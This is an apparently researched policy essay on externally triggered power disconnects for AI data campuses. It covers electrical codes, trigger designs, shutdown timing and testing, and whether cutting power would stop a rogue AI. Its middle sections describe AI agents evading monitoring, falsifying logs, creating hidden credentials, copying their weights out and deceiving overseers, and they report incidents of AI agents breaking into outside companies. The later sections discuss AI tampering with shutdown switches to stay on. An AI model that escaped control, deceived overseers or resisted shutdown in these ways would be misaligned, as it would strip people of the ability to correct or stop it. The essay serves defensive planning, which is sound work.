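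The closest precedent is the emergency power-off button in computer rooms. According to EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*, section 645.10 of the National Electrical Code requires a way to disconnect all electronic equipment in a room, or in zones within it. A similar control has to cut the room's dedicated cooling and close its smoke dampers. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No* gives the main reason as protecting firefighters from electrocution. Under the 2008 code text reproduced by Solar365, the button generally also has to disconnect the battery of a UPS inside the room from its load.

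However, many large data centers have no such button. The code's section on computer rooms is optional, and operators who follow it get looser wiring rules in return. The section also exempts "critical operations data systems", which include systems that must run continuously to keep a business operating. An AI company could easily claim that its systems fit this description. To use the exemption, it would need fire detection and suppression, suitable cabling, an approved procedure for removing power, and qualified staff who are always available to tell emergency crews how to carry out that procedure.

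The industry campaigned for looser rules after people had pressed emergency power-off buttons by accident or as sabotage. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* quotes Ken Brill, founder of the Uptime Institute, calling the result "a corporate heart attack". An external disconnect would bring back a control that many operators worked to remove, and would let someone else operate it. But the buttons also show that cutting power downstream of the UPS is ordinary engineering.

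Rooftop solar panels can't stop producing voltage in sunlight, so the American electrical code requires a rapid shutdown function that makes the wiring safer for firefighters. The voltage on wires outside the panel area must fall to 30 volts or less within 30 seconds. In many systems, a transmitter sends a continuous signal along the wires, and electronics at each panel cut its output when the signal stops. The batteries on an AI campus pose a similar problem, because they still hold energy after a disconnect isolates them.

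A gas turbine's own stop valves close in well under a second when its controls detect a dangerous fault. Pipeline valves are slower, and federal rules give operators of certain newer pipelines up to 30 minutes to close the valves around a rupture once they have identified it. A pipeline company could therefore back up a disconnect inside the campus, but it would be a poor substitute for one.

### Three ways to trigger it

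The simplest method is to order a person on site to cut the power. Whoever is authorized to trigger the shutdown phones or messages that person, who checks that the order is genuine and then opens the breakers. The check might require matching codes from two officials and a call back to a number agreed in advance. The person on site could be an employee or an official stationed there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at American reactors, although they don't operate the controls.

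This method needs little new equipment and leaves the last step to human judgment. It takes minutes, and it fails if nobody answers or whoever answers refuses. Colgan and colleagues write that a shutdown by the facility itself might fail if the operator is "unwilling, unreachable, or compromised." A resident official would reduce the risk of refusal, but an AI system might deceive an official just as it might deceive an employee.

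A remote signal avoids that dependence. With direct transfer trip, the command usually travels over a dedicated telephone or fiber line and takes milliseconds. Ropp found that utilities' time limits for disconnecting generators range from 160 milliseconds to 5 seconds, and that direct transfer trip can meet the shortest of these. The research institute EPRI describes it as part of the usual protection for larger on-site generators. GE Vernova makes a wireless version that also confirms the breaker's position within 150 milliseconds.

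Ropp collected installation costs ranging from $25,000 for a radio link in New York to about $610,000 for a project in California. An AI campus would need more than one link, plus wiring to dozens of breakers, but the signal path would still be a tiny part of the project's multibillion-dollar cost.

The alternative is a permission signal, which the trigger-holder sends continuously as long as the site is allowed to run. If the signal stops, the computers lose power. Ropp describes a version for local generators in which the signal travels along the power line, so one transmitter can cover every generator on the line.

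A remote command and a permission signal act on different parts of the breaker. A remote command typically energizes a coil called a shunt trip, which opens the breaker. If the line is broken, the command never reaches the coil and the breaker stays closed. The system can sound an alarm when the line fails, but the campus will run without a working disconnect until someone repairs the line. A permission signal instead keeps current flowing through a part called an undervoltage release. If the line breaks, the current stops and a spring opens the breaker, causing an unwanted shutdown.

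Utilities have long experience with this trade-off. T&D World's *Improving the Reliability and Security of Distribution Automation Networks* explains that utilities' transfer trip systems often disconnect a generator when communication fails, so that it can't energize a line under repair. One of Dominion's solar farms used such a system over leased telephone wires and went offline whenever a wire or an amplifier failed.

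The cellular replacement waited four minutes for a lost connection to recover before disconnecting the site. It still took the site offline four times, and event reports showed that the connection returned within a minute of each shutdown. Fix and colleagues recommended dropping the automatic disconnect and relying on local protection equipment. Dominion's operations staff agreed to let the sites run without communication during normal hours. That makes sense for a solar farm, because the local equipment can detect an electrical fault by itself. An AI campus has no equivalent fallback, because voltage sensors can't detect a dangerous AI model.

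False shutdowns would also do more harm at an AI campus. A site that aims for 99.999% availability can be down for only about five minutes a year. A false shutdown that took six hours to recover from would use up almost 70 years of that allowance.

Extra links can reduce the problem. Suppose each of three links is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If the site stops only when at least two are down at once, it would lack permission for about a minute and a half a year. This assumes that the links fail independently, so they can't share a cable trench or a power supply. The signal could also carry an explicit stop command, which would take effect immediately, while loss of the signal would stop the site only after, say, 15 minutes. That combination seems the most sensible for a campus whose operator might not cooperate.

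Whichever method the law required, the receiver should be wired directly to the breakers, not through the campus's energy management software. Ropp reports that utilities are reluctant to depend on protection inside customers' equipment because they can't see when its settings or software change. A trigger-holder would have the same worry, and an AI might have compromised the energy management software.

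### From the order to dark racks

*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) models an AI site with no grid connection, where eight 40 megavolt-ampere gas turbines can just meet peak demand and two more provide a reserve. The example below borrows that plant. All other features of the campus are assumed:

- ten running turbines that can each deliver 36 MW;
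- 240 MW of computers in eight equal halls, and 40 MW of cooling and other equipment;
- a partly charged battery that can absorb or deliver 80 MW;
- 96 centralized UPS units of 2.5 MW each, with external switches on their outputs and bypasses.

| Time after the order | What happens | Computers with power | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | The trigger-holder sends the order, and two officials start to authenticate it | 240 MW | Assumed |
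| 5 min | The signal opens the breakers for the network rooms and the first hall, and lockouts hold them open | 210 MW | Five minutes for authentication assumed; less than a second for the signal and breakers |
| 5 min 10 s | The turbines have reduced their output by 30 MW, and the battery stops absorbing the surplus | 210 MW | Calculated from an assumed rate |
| 5 min 15 s to 6 min 45 s | The other seven halls lose power, one every 15 seconds | 180 MW, falling to zero | Interval assumed |
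| 7 min | Meters check for current, and a backup breaker cuts the supply to any hall still drawing power | Zero, if every switch worked | 15 seconds assumed |
| 22 min | Cooling has removed the remaining heat, and the site can stop its last turbines | Zero | 15 minutes assumed |
| 67 min | Technicians have padlocked the breakers | Zero | One hour assumed |

The racks are off 6 minutes and 45 seconds after the order, and authentication takes five of those minutes. Faster breakers would make almost no difference. If a technician had to shut off the halls in person, at five minutes each, the last hall would be off after 45 minutes. Batteries inside the racks would add a few minutes to any of these times.

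The 15-second interval is based on how quickly the turbines can lower their output. If they can lower it as fast as they can raise it, by half their capacity per minute, ten turbines can cut 3 MW per second and adjust to the loss of a 30 MW hall in 10 seconds. Until they do, the battery absorbs the surplus power, taking in only about a third of a megawatt-hour over the whole sequence.

### Sudden load loss, cooling and shutdown by hall

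Opening every switch at once would save 105 seconds but could knock out the turbines, which speed up when they suddenly lose their load. In the July 2026 event in Virginia, Power Magazine pointed out, the grid's power plants had to respond to a loss of less than 4% of PJM's demand. On the islanded campus, a simultaneous cut would remove 86% of the load, and the campus's turbines would have to respond alone.

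By a rough calculation, the fuel controls would have only about 1 to 1.5 seconds to react before the turbines reached 10% above normal speed, a common point for emergency shutdown. Suppose the turbines have a combined rating of 400 megavolt-amperes and store enough rotational energy to supply that rating for three seconds. A sudden surplus of 240 MW would raise the frequency by about 6 hertz per second, so it would go from 60 hertz to the shutdown point of 66 hertz in one second. If the battery absorbed 80 MW, the same rise would take a second and a half.

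Acharya (2025), in *Stability and Operation Considerations for an Off-Grid Data Center*, studied a much larger site for the turbine maker GE Vernova, with 2.1 GW of load and a 550 MW battery. In a simulated fault, the data center's UPS units dropped part of the load and the frequency rose, so several generators had to trip to contain the rise. Acharya recommends fast shutdown of surplus generators, batteries that charge during the surplus, and turbines that can survive losing their full load. In *Trip to FSNL (full speed no load)*, an online discussion among turbine engineers, one contributor warns that many things have to work correctly for a turbine to survive that loss. The turbine has to cut its fuel quickly enough to avoid overspeed, but not so far that the flame goes out.

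If the turbines trip, the computers lose power, as officials intend, but so do cooling, fire pumps, lighting and the doors that let emergency crews in. A large turbine that stops while hot also needs oil circulation and slow turning, often for many hours, or its shaft can bend. The campus therefore needs a small separate supply for safety equipment, which should be wired so that it cannot feed the racks, because even 3 MW could run 1,500 chips.

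Cooling needs power for only a short time after the computers shut down. Chips stop producing heat almost immediately when they lose electricity, so the pumps only have to remove the heat left in the equipment. Cutting the cooling instead would also stop the computers eventually, but it could damage them and would rely on each server's own temperature protection.

Shutdown by hall also lets officials stop one company's computers and leave another's running, provided the wiring allows it. In *Data center*, a thread on an electricians' forum, one user describes two computer rooms that share a UPS. The customer wants an emergency cut in one room not to affect the other, and the user suggests tripping the individual breakers that feed the room instead of the shared UPS. An AI campus would need the same separation, plus a reliable record of who uses each hall. A single AI system may also run in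 several halls at once, and cutting power to only some of them would leave part of it working.

In a staged shutdown, an AI system can keep computing for up to 105 seconds after the first hall goes dark. The sequence above therefore cuts power to the network rooms first. These rooms use little electricity, so cutting their power would barely change the load on the turbines, and it would isolate the campus if all outside connections passed through them. Cellular modems or satellite links elsewhere on the site would keep the campus connected.

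### Testing without stopping the site

Operators can't simply test the whole system by switching off the campus every few months. NAES's *Five Nines Without a Grid* warns that full-load rejection tests, which suddenly remove all the load from the generators, shouldn't be done lightly at gigawatt scale. NAES runs power plants and sells help with such testing, but turbine engineers share the concern. It recommends computer simulations and tests that connect the real controllers to a simulated power system. These can show whether the turbines should survive the shutdown sequence, but not whether a particular breaker has rusted shut.

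Engineers can test the real equipment in parts. They can block the last connection to the breaker and send a genuine order, which tests the authentication, the signal path and the receiver. The Virginia solar systems have a local setting that lets technicians test any component while the rest stays active. But the disconnect can't act where that setting is off, so an AI campus would have to alert the trigger-holder whenever someone switched it off.

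Engineers have to open a breaker to test it. Where two separate paths supply each rack, they can open the breaker on one path while the other carries the load, then test the other breaker on another day. This proves that each breaker opens, but not that both would open together. Halls built only for training may lack a second path, in which case tests would have to wait for maintenance or a gap between training runs. The best time for a complete test is before the chips arrive, when builders connect large electric heaters, called load banks, in place of the computers.

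Regular tests matter because the disconnect has many breakers. If each of the 96 UPS switches has a 1% chance per year of developing a hidden fault that would keep it closed, then with annual tests an average of 0.5% would be faulty at any moment. The chance that all 96 would open on command would be 62%. Quarterly tests would raise it to 89%. A single stuck switch would leave 2.5 MW of computers running, about 1% of the total. The backup breaker in the timed sequence would then cut the supply to the whole hall, and the UPS battery would run down.

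A test should also include an attempt to turn the power back on. Engineers open the listed breakers for one hall, confirm that the racks have no voltage, and then try to restart the supply through the normal controls. If the racks stay without power, the lockout works and no other source was feeding that hall at the time. Inspectors would have to repeat the test after every new turbine, battery or cable, because the result holds only until someone changes the wiring.

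## Would cutting the power stop a dangerous AI system?

A working disconnect turns off the computers at one site. It stops an AI system only if someone recognizes the danger while the system still depends on those computers. Political scientist Jeff Colgan and colleagues examined the problem in October 2026 for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, which he directs. They concluded that if an AI system escaped control in the United States at that time, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power quickly.

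### The Brown University report

The Brown paper covers American authority over the sites where companies run finished models for users. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so a model can run in many more places than could have trained it, and those places are smaller and harder to spot. The paper leaves out other countries and controls built into the model. It also leaves out misuse by a person and ordinary malfunctions, because in those cases officials can order an owner to act.

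Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses in order of escalation, with cutting the power last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company deploying the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection and canceling of credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or passwords that no human knows about |
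| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on computers outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Officials must reach many private parties under untested legal powers, and may miss a path |
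| 6 | Cutting the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The first two steps already look unreliable. Colgan and colleagues see signs from testing that AI agents may be able to evade monitoring, and they note that agents have obtained and used credentials their operators did not know about.

Cutting the power matters only once the other five responses have failed. The paper gives four reasons they might: the developer may refuse to act, it may be unable to act, the system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. All four could happen together without coincidence, because a capable system could cause them by deceiving or coercing the people in charge.

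The sixth rung would have no effect on a campus that does not depend on the grid. The ladder does not include an externally triggered disconnect inside the site, which would have the same physical effect as the fourth rung, a facility shutdown, but would not need the operator's consent.

The paper's example is deliberately moderate, since officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. In it, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased computers in a shared data center. The license restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the model's developer no way to shut off the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list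 of what it can reach. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and feeds the firm false logs that show nothing wrong.

Cutting power to the right racks would stop this agent. But opening the building's main breakers would also shut down the other tenants' computers, and a law aimed at the largest campuses probably wouldn't cover a few leased racks. The example supports switches on individual halls in ordinary data centers more than it supports a disconnect at a site with its own power plant.

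### Why a power cut could fail

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order could fail, including trouble locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. The agent is hard to locate because a company's billing records show who pays for computing but not necessarily which building it happens in. Cloud providers can also move work between buildings without telling the customer.

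The paper cites two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. The incidents in Virginia fit that description. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reported that the February 2025 incident involved roughly 40 data centers, which had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes.

Off-grid sites can have backup power too. In the summer of 2026, a small off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel generators instead, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). The same article mentions that the Abilene campus, by contrast, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of trouble with its power and cooling equipment. Losing a power source can therefore stop a large campus, but officials can't rely on a power cut to do so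 unless they know what backup the site has.

Legal obstacles could cause the longest delay. Colgan and colleagues regard the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown if a company won't act voluntarily. However, Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) points out that the agent might have copied itself elsewhere by the time a court order took effect.

The paper argues that current proposals settle who decides on a shutdown but not how to carry it out. That criticism fits the AI Kill Switch Act, which relies on the company to execute the order. It applies less well to Britain's new clause 12, which provides for equipment, a secure channel and drills, but the paper does not cover British law.

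### A training run at one campus

Cutting a site's power is most effective against a training run. The chips work in step, so the run halts when a large share of them lose power. If the developer saves a copy of the weights every 30 minutes, the shutdown destroys at most half an hour of progress.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University separates containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from neutralization, which removes the threat. If a system has only been contained, restoring power brings the threat back. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests that data centers restart in a "safe mode" that allows diagnosis before normal work resumes. At a training campus, that could mean powering the storage and a few isolated machines so investigators can examine the saved model while the rest of the site stays locked out.

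Before cutting the power, officials need to know that the whole training run is on this campus, since a developer can spread one run over several. They also need to know whether copies of the model are running anywhere else, because companies test partly trained models while training continues, often on separate machines. A dangerous version could still be running in a research office after the campus that produced it loses power.

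The developer has most of this information and can normally stop the run with a software command. A power disconnect helps only if the developer refuses or the command no longer works.

### A model served from many sites

Cutting the power at one site does little to stop a popular model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull." If a model runs equally at 20 sites and one loses power, the service loses 5% of its capacity. Load-balancing software sends users' requests to the other 19 sites, and most users notice a slower answer at worst.

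To stop such a model by cutting power, officials would need a complete list of the sites, including those owned by cloud companies or located abroad. Every site would need a disconnect, and someone would have to trigger them all at nearly the same time. Officials would also need to know what else runs at each site, because the same halls may serve hospitals or banks.

Gruetzemacher doubts that an emergency would often call for shutting down just two or three data centers. A problem that has spread beyond one facility probably involves a distributed system or many agents acting together, so the response would have to go straight to whole cloud regions or parts of the network. In Gruetzemacher's scheme, measures confined to one data center belong to the mildest class of response. The next class covers wider restrictions on computing and networks, and the most severe includes shutting down power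 systems on which billions of people depend.

An order to the developer works much better in this case, as long as the developer obeys. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarizing an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, notes that the June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models amounted to a worldwide shutdown. Without the company's compliance, the same result would have required cutting power in several countries at once.

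In the essay *Un-unpluggability*, Oliver Sourbut argues that how hard a system is to unplug depends on its context. An official would hesitate far longer to stop a model that thousands of businesses depend on than to stop the same model in a laboratory, and an external power switch would not remove that hesitation. In a version of the essay titled *Can't we just unplug it?*, Sourbut writes that faster shutdown of servers or data centers "may be a minor palliative" if AI capabilities grow very rapidly.

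### An agent that has copied itself

An agent that has copied its model to other computers can survive the loss of its original site. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer in about 13 minutes.

The copy would not need a large campus either. Eight advanced chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each can hold the terabyte and leave room for the calculations. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they draw 16 kilowatts, one fifteen-thousandth of the power of a campus with 240 megawatts of computers. An agent could rent a machine with these chips using stolen money or a stolen account. Law enforcement might trace the payment to a cloud provider, which could then close the account, so a copy on a rented machine is easier to find than one on a hacked server.

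Disconnecting the original campus would still take away most of the agent's computing power. One copy on eight chips can do far less than thousands of copies working at once, and it can't train a stronger successor. Cutting the power could therefore slow the agent even after it had escaped, but officials would have to search for the remaining copies, and the agent would know they were searching.

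Gruetzemacher calls the best moment to act the "self-exfiltration window", when a system has just gained independence but still needs computers that people can identify and has not set up a presence elsewhere. After that, people may face a swarm of small agents spread over cloud servers and consumer devices. Gruetzemacher also imagines an agent that hides pieces of its weights on many people's devices, along with a program that watches the news and reassembles the agent once governments relax their precautions. This scenario is speculative, and running a large model this way would be extremely slow, but it shows why cutting power to a campus doesn't prove that the danger has passed.

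In a 2025 paper for the research organization RAND, Michael Vermeer explored what governments could do about a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. He considered three options, which were damaging electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear burst, shutting down the global internet, and deploying specialized AI tools. One such tool would hunt the rogue system, and another would multiply quickly to compete with it for computing resources. Vermeer found that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable and urged planning before a crisis. Switching off one campus is cheaper and more precise than any of these options, which is a good reason to prepare to do it early.

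Cutting the power may not stop an agent that has already copied itself elsewhere. Network records can show a large outgoing transfer, but an agent able to falsify logs might hide one. Colgan and colleagues concede that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and order the power cut.

### How quickly people noticed in July 2026

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 provides some evidence on detection. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into parts of its infrastructure. Cohesity's *When AI agents go rogue* reports that OpenAI said five days later that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI may have known earlier, but an official relying on public statements would have known for five days that an AI attack had taken place without knowing whose computers to switch off. The switching sequence worked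 out for a 240 MW site takes less than seven minutes, about a thousandth of that time.

Other incidents went unrecognized for longer. After the OpenAI disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*. The earliest apparently went unnoticed for nearly three months or longer, and nobody can cut the power in response to an incident they don't know about.

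OpenAI's models reached the internet by exploiting an unknown vulnerability, while Anthropic's got there through a connection that an outside vendor had mistakenly left open. In both cases, a test that was supposed to stay inside one company reached another.

These incidents are weaker evidence on self-copying. An agent can break into a distant computer while its model keeps running on its developer's chips and sends commands over the network. If OpenAI's agents worked that way, cutting power at the right site would have stopped them, even though they had reached another company's systems. Investigators would therefore need to establish quickly whether the model itself had spread to other computers or had only gained access to them.

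Better warning would help more than faster circuit breakers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes borrowing a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for military threats. Analysts agree beforehand on the signs that would precede a crisis and then monitor for them. For a power shutdown, those signs could include unexplained outgoing data transfers or credentials that no employee had created. Agreeing on them in advance would also reduce the time officials spend arguing over whether a system is out of control.

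### Does a physical switch fail independently?

Supporters argue that physical controls add protection because they fail for different reasons than software does. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, an essay on energy policy, argues that the weaknesses of energy controls are only partly correlated with those of controls on software, laboratories, cloud services or chips. For example, a flaw that lets an AI system ignore a shutdown command does not prevent a circuit breaker from opening.

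In related work, as Gruetzemacher describes it, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater want security systems to rest on physical limits that even a superintelligent AI can't get around. The AI would then have to use methods with a significant chance of failure or discovery, such as persuading people. A hard-wired disconnect fits this approach well. Opening the circuit physically cuts the power, so an AI system would have to influence the people who decide whether to open it.

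The benefit of adding an external power disconnect to a software shutdown depends on how often both would fail in the same emergency. Suppose each fails in 10% of emergencies. If the failures are independent, both fail in only 1% of emergencies, so adding the disconnect cuts the risk of a failed shutdown by nine tenths. But suppose that in 5% of emergencies nobody notices the danger in time to use either control, and that when someone does notice, the two controls fail independently. Each control still fails 10% of the time, but both now fail in about 5.3% of emergencies, so adding the disconnect only roughly halves the risk.

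Monitoring is probably the largest shared weakness. The trigger-holder would learn of most problems from the company's own logs, which the agent in the Brown scenario falsifies. Power meters don't solve this, since a dangerous calculation can draw as much electricity as a harmless one. Reports from victims are more independent of the developer. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the July break-in on its own systems, which OpenAI did not run. A trigger-holder who received such reports directly would not have to wait for the developer to recognize its own failure.

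The two controls may also depend on the same people. If officials ask the company's engineers whether a shutdown is necessary, an agent that has deceived those engineers has also misled the officials. A trigger-holder with its own technical staff would be less exposed to this deception, but the staff would still need access to the company's systems to judge what was happening, and they would need practice. According to Gruetzemacher, RAND's planning framework for these emergencies, by Somani and colleagues, emphasizes organizations' readiness and coordination.

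Colgan and colleagues warn that an agent might compromise the IT that carries a shutdown order. Using a dedicated line to the breakers instead of a shared network removes much of that risk. Gruetzemacher recommends that an automatic circuit breaker disconnect by default if its own mechanism is compromised.

Gruetzemacher recommends automatic breakers mainly for accidental loss of control, in which many AI systems interact faster than people can supervise them. Breaking the connection is often enough to end such an incident, and a quick reset limits the damage from a false alarm. Against a system that actively resists, Gruetzemacher favors deliberate steps that stay in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone. An external disconnect with a lockout fits the second approach because it is useful partly for being hard to reverse.

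### When the disconnect would make the difference

An external disconnect at a self-powered campus would be decisive only in fairly narrow circumstances. The dangerous system must depend on that campus, with no working copy elsewhere that could do comparable harm. The operator must be unwilling or unable to stop it, since otherwise an ordinary shutdown would be enough. Someone outside the company must also have enough trustworthy evidence to identify the site and the right data halls before the system moves elsewhere.

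Whoever holds the trigger then needs the authority to act at once and a switch that cuts off every power source. The power has to stay off until investigators have dealt with the saved weights and checked for copies.

A power shutdown is best suited to a model that is still in training or that a company uses only for its own research, because such a model may need thousands of chips in one place and few outsiders depend on it. Some of the largest campuses now under development, where such models could run, will generate their own power. An internal disconnect would be more useful there than cutting the grid connection. A shutdown is poorly suited to a model already available to the public from dozens of sites, however those sites are powered.

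A power shutdown is more likely to stop a model from being copied out if operators limit how fast data can leave the site. If an agent began copying the one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection at the moment of the order, and the network rooms lost power five minutes later, just over a third of the model would have left. If the agent had started an hour earlier, it would have copied the whole model. With a limit of 10 megabits per second on all outgoing traffic, the same transfer would take more than nine days. If such a limit had been in force during the five days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's statement, an agent trying to copy a model of that size would have got only about half of it out. A training campus could probably work under this limit if staff moved finished models out by a separate, guarded route.

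## Could the disconnect be attacked or wrongly used?

A switch that lets officials shut down an AI campus also gives attackers a target. A hacker who gained control of the trigger could shut the site down when there was no emergency. A hacker who tampered with the switch could keep it from cutting power in a real emergency, and an AI system trying to stay on would have a reason to do the same. Attackers might also use the line that carries the shutdown order to break into the site and reach its valuable model weights. Authorized officials might use the switch by mistake or for reasons the law never intended.

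Engineers had a similar argument in 2010, when Britain was planning to replace 47 million gas and electricity meters with models that suppliers could turn off remotely. The Register's *Smart meters pose hacker kill-switch risk, warn boffins* (2010) reported a warning from Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria of the University of Cambridge. Until then, cutting off a country's electricity had meant attacking power plants and transmission lines, which were increasingly well defended. With a switch in every meter, an attacker would need only the right commands and the cryptographic keys that authenticate them. A faulty software update could do the same damage by accident. Anderson and Fuloria wanted a local override and shared control in place before the rollout. Researchers at the security firm IOActive, who had found similar weaknesses, added that fixing meters after installation would probably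 cost too much.

Britain went ahead with the meters. DCC, the company that runs their data network, admits only registered energy suppliers and network operators. Its operations centers scan more than 40 million messages a day for anything unusual. An AI disconnect would be much easier to monitor, because with only a few dozen campuses and no traffic except scheduled tests, a person could check every order.

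### Attackers who opened breakers and stopped turbines

Anyone who can impersonate the owner of a remote switch can use it. On 23 December 2015, attackers hacked three regional power companies in Ukraine and opened breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's account of the attack, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, is based on interviews with company staff because the American investigators could not examine the technical evidence.

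The companies believed the attackers had obtained valid passwords beforehand. The attackers operated the breakers through remote-access software and struck all three companies within half an hour. They also wiped computers, corrupted devices that linked the control rooms to the substations, and reportedly scheduled the servers' UPS units to switch off. A disconnect at the UPS outputs of an AI campus would deliberately create a similar way to cut power to servers remotely, so its designers would have to keep it off the interface that staff use to manage the UPS.

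In a more recent attack, in December 2025, attackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a Polish plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. Operators responded quickly and nobody lost heat. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reports that the attackers came in through a private section of a cellular network, where a wrong setting let any device communicate with any other (*Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, 2026). It believes this was the first attack of its kind and that many organizations use the same setting.

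Cellular links are a cheap way to carry a trip command, and Dominion used one for its solar farms. If the receivers at every AI campus shared a private network set up like the Polish one, an intruder who reached one receiver could try to reach the others.

The attackers in Ukraine and Poland wanted equipment to stop, but attackers using the TRITON malware targeted the safety controllers that shut a plant down in an emergency. In 2017 they moved through the networks of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East to reach these controllers. The malware gave them complete remote control, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). But it had bugs, and the plant shut down after several controllers detected a fault. Dark Reading describes two such shutdowns and a US indictment alleging that the attackers aimed to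 cause extensive damage. Weeks later, one attacker returned to look for records of how the company had responded.

A false trip at an AI campus would be expensive but noticed within seconds, while a disabled switch can go unnoticed until someone tests it or needs it. The controllers at the petrochemical plant put it into a safe state when they detected a fault. An AI disconnect could similarly cut the power when it detects a fault, but this would cause more unwanted shutdowns. The FBI advises owners to keep safety systems on isolated networks and in locked cabinets, and to sound an alarm whenever someone turns a controller's key to the position that allows reprogramming.

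### Off switches in imported equipment

Governments are now trying to remove remote off switches from inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. Most inverters connect to the internet for maintenance and updates. Christoph Podewils, who heads a European solar manufacturers' association, told DW that all inverter companies have "something like a kill switch".

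The worry in Europe is how much generating capacity a few vendors control. In *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid*, Groothuis (2025), a Dutch member of the European Parliament, told the European Commission that six Chinese vendors control more than 219 GW of inverters, a hundred times the 2.2 GW loss that preceded Spain's blackout that year. Groothuis was warning about what the vendors could do and did not describe any actual misuse.

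In July, the American telecommunications regulator, the FCC (2026), stopped approving new foreign-made inverters for sale after national security agencies found that foreign firms could use remote connections to turn inverters off. The Defense Department or Homeland Security can exempt models from the ban. The initial finding covered inverters with parts for remote communication, control or monitoring, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

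The European Union has taken a narrower approach, withholding its funding from projects that use inverters from China and other countries it considers high-risk, starting with grid-connected projects in November 2026 (dates from S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy*, 2026). IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) notes that Lithuania has restricted remote control itself since May 2025 and extended the rules to existing installations a year later. Lithuania's approach is the more useful model for an AI disconnect, since a domestically made switch can also have an insecure remote connection.

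Large batteries need inverters too, so a self-powered campus may already contain equipment that a supplier can switch off remotely. A required disconnect would add a second remote control, and the government would have to check the origin of every modem and relay in it.

### What AI changes

The attacks in Ukraine probably took a lot of reconnaissance, which AI makes easier. In August 2026, five American agencies warned that hackers were using AI-written scripts to probe Siemens controllers, small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes scripts that pass for ordinary monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's memory. The agencies thought the hackers were still preparing. The targets include safety controllers, and the agencies list tampering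 with emergency shutdown systems among the possible results. The hackers look for controllers exposed to the internet with old software or weak passwords, so a disconnect with those weaknesses would be an easy target.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed it at first, but it got stuck in the office-network part, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. It later became the first model to complete all seven steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Developers have since released stronger models.

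Some AI models appear to be better than others at planning such an attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked for complete attack plans. Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts, while three that Frenos counted as frontier models succeeded in 18% to 32%. The gap is hard to explain because Frenos did not name the models, and an attacker would still have to carry out the plan to open a breaker. But Sabin points out that even a failed attack may disrupt industrial equipment, which can be very sensitive to unexpected commands.

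Owners of a disconnect would have to keep defending it against increasingly capable AI cyberattacks for as long as the campus runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone had been doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. At that rate, the tasks would be about 200 times longer after three years. The Decoder reports that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months, and users can remove the downloadable models' safeguards.

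Engineers designing the disconnect would have to assume that the AI is looking for a way past it, which most safety engineers don't have to assume about the hazards they work on. After the cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, CISA advised operators to plan for a control system that is actively working against safe operation, and this advice fits an AI campus well. Plain relays with fixed wiring suit this threat better than programmable controllers because nobody can send new software to a relay.

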